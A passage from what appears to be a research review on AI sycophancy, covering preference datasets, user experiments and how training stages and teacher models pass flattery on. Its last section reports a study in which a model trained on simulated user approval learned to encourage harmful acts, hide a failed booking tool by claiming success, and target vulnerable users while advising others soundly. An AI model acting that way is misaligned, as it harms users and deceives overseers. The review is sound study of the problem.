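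The study's design should also count for more than the researchers' affiliation. The researchers separated valid claims from mistaken ones, used two datasets that other organisations had collected, and released their code. The main weakness is that they did not train a model on the choices they examined, so they could not observe what it would learn.

That weakness matters because counting agreement in a dataset can miss the dataset's effect on a model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on pairs of answers, with the preferred answer from one model and the rejected answer from another, so no human preference for flattery was involved. Only 5.93% of the preferred answers agreed with the user, against 6.41% of the rejected ones, yet sycophancy still passed to the trained model. The signal seems to have been spread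 thinly across many ordinary-looking examples. A near-zero gap in agreement between preferred and rejected answers is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe to train on.

### Comfort, vagueness and accepted premises

Many requests for advice contain no claim that a grader can check. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for three subtler behaviours in preference data: validating the user's feelings or perspective, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing of a problem. They examined pairs of answers to 1,445 advice questions from three datasets, along with 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

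| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences were statistically significant for validation and indirectness but not for framing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy, their term for protecting a user's self-image too much.

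The evidence is weaker than that of Bhattacharjee and colleagues in one respect, because the comparison does not separate deserved from undeserved comfort. Someone who prefers a kind reply after a bereavement would add to the validation gap. AI also made a few of the choices. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took 99 of its 1,404 questions from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by AI.

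These small gaps are hard to reconcile with how chatbots behave. Across eleven models, chatbots validated people asking for advice 72% of the time, while human advisers did so 22% of the time. A five-point difference between preferred and rejected answers could explain this only if training greatly amplified it. Preferences are even less likely to explain why models accepted the user's framing 28 percentage points more often than people did, since raters did not prefer answers that did this. At least this form of sycophancy probably has another source, such as the text and example answers that models learn from before anyone rates them.

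Preference training can also reduce flattery if a developer supplies different preferences. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer validated the user only when human advisers had done so. Before training, the model validated advice-seekers 59 percentage points more often than people did. Afterwards, it validated them 12 points less often than people did, which suggests that the training overshot.

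### Who was asked, and how

The three datasets in the Meta study are all records of "human preferences", but they came from different people doing different jobs.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers | Visitors to a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| Their role | To pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request | To vote on answers to their own prompts | To choose for a project designed to study diverse values |
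| What they compared | Two answers | Two answers, usually from different models | Four answers |
| Examples with a moral or interpersonal claim | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| Examples with a claim about the user's self-image | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |

A voter on Chatbot Arena has a personal stake in the answer. If the prompt describes a quarrel with a partner, the voter may well be part of it. Crowdworkers who only imagine being the user have less reason to mind a correction. This fits the large difference between the two datasets on mistaken moral claims, and Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

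The records cannot prove this explanation, because the conversations and the available answers differed as well. To isolate the effect of role, researchers would need to show the same answers to people in each role. Community Alignment's gap was also small among its English examples (+0.7%), so language is unlikely to be the main reason for it. Its annotators did not consistently resist flattery either. Those in the United States favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1% when the user made a mistaken factual claim, but the less agreeable one by 14.2% when the user made a disputed claim about themselves.

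Even so, a company that trains on "what users prefer" has already chosen whether to ask the user or a bystander, whether to ask which answer they like or which is more helpful, and which conversations to include. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking, before training, for which kinds of claim people reward undeserved agreement. A company could do both without overruling its users.

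### Competing for public votes

Chatbot Arena publishes a prominent ranking of models based on its visitors' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing a version this way works like best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it favours whatever wins votes.

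Companies could also train their models on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard. But they disclosed this, and their complaint about private testing is based on records of which models appeared on the site.

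This is good evidence that companies selected models to win votes and could also tune them to do so. It supports one step in Goedecke's argument that leaderboards encouraged sycophancy. The Meta study supports another, since voters on the same site tended to choose the more agreeable answer, including when the user was morally mistaken. But Singh and colleagues did not measure flattery, so they cannot say whether the winning versions were more sycophantic than the ones companies discarded. The companies that tested those versions are best placed to find out by comparing them.

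## Experiments on how users respond to flattery

Preference datasets show which answers people picked, but those answers usually differed in several ways. Experimenters can isolate the effect of flattery by randomly assigning people to a more or less flattering chatbot. In most of these experiments, people liked a chatbot that took their side better than one that challenged them. But their preference for flattery had limits, and the experiments that lasted several weeks found little lasting benefit from it.

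### The experiments in *Science*

Cheng and colleagues began by measuring how often chatbots endorse something the user has done or plans to do. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. The researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design.
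- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The headline finding, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, matches the average of these three figures, so it seems to mean 49 percentage points rather than a ratio. For general advice, a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The rates for general advice and harmful acts exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The median model had only 885 general advice replies that counted, so a chatbot that usually weighed both sides could still get a high score.

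The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In study 2a, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. Some replies had a warm, human-like style and others a machine-like one. In study 2b, 801 people each read a machine-like reply, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. In study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

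The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Study 2a (imagined dispute) | Study 2b (imagined dispute) | Study 3 (own conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
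| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, flattery raised their conviction that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger, up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing one.

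These effects on people's judgement did not change significantly when the reply had a warmer style or when people believed a human had written it, although people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it.

The live-chat results are the most relevant to real products, because the flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. But the experiments compared approval only with disapproval. They had no group that received no advice, and the researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people less certain.

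The experiments also measured preference narrowly. Participants rated the quality of one reply or one eight-turn chat and said how likely they were to return with similar questions. Nobody chose between two chatbots, and the researchers did not check whether anyone came back.

### What people prefer flattery to

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to cite useful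 advice as a reason than those who chose another chatbot.

People also seem to like validation in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people have a "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI.

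However, a company deciding how to change its chatbot starts with a model that already flatters users. Two experiments compared extra flattery with a model's default behaviour, and neither found that users wanted more.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, the default, a mildly flattering version and a strongly flattering one. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on their emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and rated the flattering versions about the same as the default. The finished emails were of similar quality whichever version people used.

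In a separate test without participants, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. If these results hold for real products, making the default firmer would improve accuracy but lose some approval, and making it more flattering would reduce accuracy for no benefit. But Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

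*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a much larger sample and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with a default chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning in the default chats and 77% did in the more sycophantic ones.

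Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a request the researchers granted for some of them. All three differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. The choice of model had a larger effect, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. A company that wants people to return may therefore gain more from a better model than from a more flattering one.

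Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm than most experts expected. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% predicted that sycophantic advice would push people with opposite leanings further apart. The default chatbot instead brought their decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Extra sycophancy removed most of this convergence but did not push people apart. This does not contradict the *Science* results, because investing money is very different from quarrelling with a partner. It also shows why a comparison group without a chatbot is useful, since a flattering adviser can still give people information they would otherwise have missed.

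### When flattery backfires

People are less receptive to flattery when they notice it. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or stayed neutral in tone, and either moved towards their opinion or kept presenting both sides. When the chatbot praised people, they found it less authentic if it also moved towards their opinion (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it kept presenting both sides (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it moved towards their opinion (4.09 against 3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more.

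Several participants compared the chatbot that praised and agreed with them to a "yes man". Some who used the neutral chatbot that agreed with them thought it did so because their arguments were good. If users mainly penalize obvious flattery, a company that trains on their approval could end up with a chatbot that flatters less openly but agrees just as much.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic a chatbot seems, reports similar findings. People trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious and more when they found it excited. Whether they saw it as uncritically agreeable made almost no difference to their trust.

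Users also seem to lose trust more easily when they can check a chatbot's answers. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell during the task, while trust rose in the control group. A person asking about a family quarrel can't check the answer in this way, which may be why flattery did better in the *Science* experiments.

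### What happens over several weeks

Researchers can learn little about the effects of regular use from a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, many involving a questionable plan such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

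People with the flattering chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference needs replication because it is small and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. People with the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with others, and the researchers found no difference in intellectual humility or emotional well-being.

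Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied warmth instead of agreement. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". When made more relationship-seeking, it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

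The researchers measured liking (how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot) separately from wanting (signs that they sought more of it). At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over those sessions, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, and those who had used a warm version were more interested in future AI companionship. Warmth had no discernible effect on users' emotional or social health, and they did not find the warm versions more helpful.

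People liked the moderately warm version most and the warmest version less. Increasing flattery did not keep raising approval either.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Some of these participants used the cold versions, so the figure doesn't measure how many people warmth harmed. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. They measured wanting by how sad participants felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending. Users' protests at the loss of GPT-4o are similarly hard to interpret, because people can miss a chatbot whether or not it was good for them.

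### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known long experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. They did not vary flattery. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

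People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month-long study, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this cannot account for events during the month, such as a break-up, that increased both loneliness and use. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with MIT, calls the links with daily use "not causal".

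On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused these changes.

Even comparisons between the randomised groups need care. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. Voice and text users with equal daily times may therefore be different kinds of people, which weakens the benefit of random assignment.

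Because participants were assigned at random, the difference in time shows that a company can raise use by about 40% by changing the interface. According to OpenAI's post, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice, so in this trial a design that increased use did not visibly harm people. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in that finding but also published the less favourable ones.

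### Approval now and approval later

Ratings taken right after a conversation measure momentary approval. Philosophers and economists often give more weight to what people would approve of after reflection, with better information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how far a person, judging by their later preferences, still supports the way things went. By this standard, flattery that a person enjoyed may have been bad for them, and an annoying correction may have been good. Their judgement can also depend on when they are asked, because they may regret a piece of advice after a month and be glad of it after a year.

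Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run. But their participants did not have to judge whether the month had been worthwhile, so even this trial did not measure reflective endorsement directly.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what people think once they know about the effects of flattery. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to return to it, by 0.11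 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Many users may be willing to accept flattery even if they know its effects. But they may also have thought that the warning applied to others, as the researchers suggest, and reading a banner is very different from seeing the damage in one's own life. The experiment also does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and their margins of error allow for a reduction in self-righteousness of up to 0.2 standard deviations.

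*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT and describes users who lost confidence in their own work after realising that the praise was empty. Other users valued the validation and saw it as a kind of therapy. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, so these discussions cannot show which reaction is more common.

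Asking people in advance what they want is not a reliable substitute either. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, yet their own participants were least satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot. People may put no more thought into survey answers than into ratings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses written answers, averaging 40 words, to a similar question and treats them as "top of mind" preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) found that people's stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features they rewarded, such as an answer's length and formatting.

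### From liking flattery to causing it

These experiments test only whether users like flattery, not whether any company acted on that preference. The researchers produced the flattery themselves, mostly by giving an existing model new instructions, and did not train any model on the participants' ratings.

In their discussion, Cheng and colleagues write that optimising for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement, and that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy. Their experiments support only the premise that users reward flattery, at least when the alternative is disapproval.

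People penalised a chatbot that was firmer than the default, but did not reward one that flattered more. A company whose model already flatters therefore has a commercial reason to leave it alone, and much less reason to make it flatter more. These results fit a company that knows about the flattery and accepts it better than one that keeps adding to it. They do not explain how the default became flattering.

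To study what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. They say this is consistent with companies having already matched the level of sycophancy that users prefer. It is equally consistent with models picking up the trait from similar training text and companies never removing it.

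Warmth, by contrast, has increased. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was approaching the level their participants found most appealing. Companies may have aimed for that level, or training on short-term ratings may have led to it unintentionally.

Most of these experiments had to rely on what people said they would do, but a company can use an A/B test to track whether people return over several months. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues released a preprint with evidence that flattery can raise approval while making people less willing to repair a relationship. Since that evidence became public, companies have had good reason to check whether flattery caused a rise in approval before treating the rise as proof of a better chatbot.

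## Experiments on models: where the behaviour enters

To find out when sycophancy appears, researchers test saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training. If the model was sycophantic before anyone rated its answers, users' ratings cannot explain the habit. Researchers also change one part of the training, such as the criteria for grading answers, and measure how the resulting model behaves. Companies rarely release such saved copies of their commercial chatbots, so most of this work uses small open models.

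### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares 13 checkpoints from five families of models. Each family starts with a base model, and some also include versions saved after training on example answers and after training on preferences. The researchers gave every checkpoint multiple-choice questions, both alone and after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it gave each option.

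Most earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer. That count mixes how far a claim moves a model with how sure the model was beforehand, so the researchers used three measures:

- The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, expressed as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
- The push is the amount by which the claim reduces the gap.
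- A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the gap.

Suppose a user suggests the same wrong answer to two models, and the claim pushes both equally.

| | Uncertain model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of right answer before the claim | 60% | 96% |
| Probability of suggested wrong answer before the claim | 20% | 2% |
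| Gap before the claim | 1.10 | 3.87 |
| Push | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Gap after the claim | −0.25 | 2.52 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The uncertain model now slightly favours the wrong answer, while the confident one still favours the right answer by about 12 to 1. The claim moved both models by the same amount, but the confident model would appear more resistant in a study that counted flips.

Post-training had a similar effect on the real models. It multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the second-ranked answer by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. When a claim came before the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models did, although the claim pushed them no less strongly.

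Every base model already responded to such claims and gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor's statement moved it further than a statement from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset, and the finished model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

"Deference" may be too strong a word for much of this. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. A professor's or user's opinion pushed base models only about one unit further than this bare mention did. Post-training raised this difference to between two and four units in three model families but hardly changed it in the Llama family. The tendency therefore comes from pretraining, but its strength depends on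 how a developer trains the model afterwards.

The pattern was different in conversation, where the researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers, especially those they were surest of. Every post-trained model gave up more answers than its base model at the same level of certainty. The finished models dropped over half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

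Naming an alternative had an even larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed 12% to 52% of answers. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most certain answers, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. Qwen2.5 was an exception, as its finished version gave up only about a quarter of its own.

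Base models also gave way. Llama 3.1's base model switched its answer on about half the questions when the user suggested a different one, regardless of how confident it had been. The claim that giving way is "largely absent" from base models holds better when the user only objects than when the user offers another answer.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Many researchers had used the name "sycophancy" for different behaviours. Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Wei and colleagues in 2023 put a user's view in the prompt, and both found that large base models already agreed with it. Hong and colleagues in 2025 pressed models repeatedly in conversation and found that post-training made them give way more. These results are compatible if models start agreeing with stated views in pretraining but learn to give way to objections mostly in post-training.

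In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues put seven kinds of misleading cue in prompts, including a suggested answer and a false record of the model's own earlier reply. In four of five model families, the base model, before post-training, flipped its answer less than 5% as many times as the finished version. Llama 3.1's base model flipped 11 times and its finished version about 5,950 times. The researchers conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility.

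The distinction between push and gap cannot explain this result, because both studies counted flips and used several of the same models, yet they found opposite patterns. The prompt format may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues counted a flip only if the model had answered correctly without the cue, and they compared base and finished models by total flips instead of rates. A base model that handled their prompts badly would have given few correct answers without the cue, so it could have recorded only a few flips.

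A larger comparison also found that post-training reduces flips in single prompts. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models on questions with two possible answers. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without pressure, base models flipped under pressure 23.3% of the time and finished models 16.3%. The improvement came mainly from stronger confidence in the right answer. Relative to that confidence, finished models were not detectably more resistant to pressure.

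Qwen2.5 was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' study. Its base model flipped about one and a half times as often as its finished version. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the developer had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. If so, a "base" model can pick up behaviour from an older chatbot's post-training, and testing it will not show what it would have learned from ordinary human writing.

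Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, compared OLMo 3's internal activity when it wrote as a sycophantic character with its activity when it wrote as the opposite. The difference gave them a direction that made the model's answers more sycophantic when added to its activity. A direction extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still worked on the finished chatbot. This shows that the model learned early how to produce sycophantic text, but not that it did so by default.

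### How one model passes the habit to another

The preference stage is unusually easy to study in OLMo 3 because the model's developers released its training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after training on example answers and 32% after training on preferences.

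In almost half of OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Such pairs are an inexpensive way to teach a model the difference between good and poor answers. However, the large model also gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 learned to give in as well.

To test the cause, the researchers trained new versions of OLMo 3 on only these pairs. With the original labels, the model gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of teacher models, the more sycophantic the preferred teacher was relative to the rejected one, the more often the trained model gave way.

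Sycophancy spread to the second model without anyone having to prefer a flattering answer, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the user-preference account. Users may still have played an earlier role, since Qwen3-32B may have become sycophantic through training on human ratings. But the second model's developer chose Qwen3-32B as the teacher and could have tested it for sycophancy first.

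By contrast, another developer's model, the official version of Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic during preference training. Its developers had drawn answers from a varied pool of models and used a language model to judge them. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on which preferences and whose answers a developer uses.

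The result also depends on which form of sycophancy researchers measure. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that preference training reduced the effect of adding the sycophantic direction to OLMo 3, but made the model give way to objections more often. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that most sycophancy arises before preference training may therefore hold for some behaviours but not for giving way to objections.

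### Rubrics, warmth and user profiles

Developers can also increase sycophancy by training models for qualities that sound desirable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as the grader. They chose twenty values they expected to encourage flattery and, for each, used one rubric that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, they tested the model on 3,328 messages.

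| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Rewards the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Rewards the opposite | 36.93% |

The headline increase of 2.95 percentage points is the difference between the first and last rows. Rewarding the value raised inappropriate agreement by only about 2 points compared with a neutral rubric. But all twenty values produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at 5.98 points, and its rubric explicitly rewarded answers that validated users' views.

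The experiment is evidence that particular wordings can make a model flatter users. Pleasant-sounding criteria do not do so automatically, since twenty randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might have increased it further.

Training for a friendly tone had a stronger effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers in a warmer style while trying to keep their content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

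Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. The paper's abstract describes increases of 10 to 30 points, but on the unmodified questions the average increase for each type of test was between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Error rates for these "cold" models ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than before. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

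One weakness is that the warm style included validating language as well as informality and empathy. The models may have learned to validate users from that language, in which case a developer could keep the friendliness and leave out the validation. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Personalisation can increase agreement without changing the model. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with particular fictional users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

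A profile of a different person had little effect, so the increase did not come simply from adding text. The effect was weaker when a long technical conversation separated the matching profile from the message, with agreement only 2.42 points above the level with no added context. Long conversations containing personal details raised agreement by about 2 points even without a profile, including when the conversations were someone else's.

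These were artificial profiles paired with messages written to exploit them. Real stored facts may be sparser or less relevant. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks, writing an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this context, and had another model judge whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

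Profiles based on the conversations increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, which became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini also became more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from long context rather than personal information.

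Users may well want a friendly chatbot that remembers them, and a company that provides one is not necessarily aiming for flattery. But the company decides what the chatbot stores, where that information goes in the prompt and whether to test the result. The variation between models also shows that a chatbot can be personalised without a large increase in sycophancy.

### From flattery to manipulation

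A model trained on users' approval might learn worse habits than agreeing with them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users, because training a chatbot to manipulate real people would be unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained it to give more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

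They created four situations:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user discusses a personal problem, such as drug use | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user considers a harmful act for the first time | A good experience after choosing the act | To leave out the risks |
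| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training, without being instructed to manipulate anyone. Its answers varied slightly, and training strengthened whichever ones the simulated users liked.

Since it is unrealistic to expect every user to reward such behaviour, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable in a further experiment on personal problems. The background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others described themselves as independent and preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and appropriate advice to the rest.

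This happened because the 2% approved only of encouragement and the 98% only of sound advice, so the model got the most approval by telling the groups apart. The effect persisted when the text no longer said outright that the vulnerable users were gullible. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would find mostly good advice.

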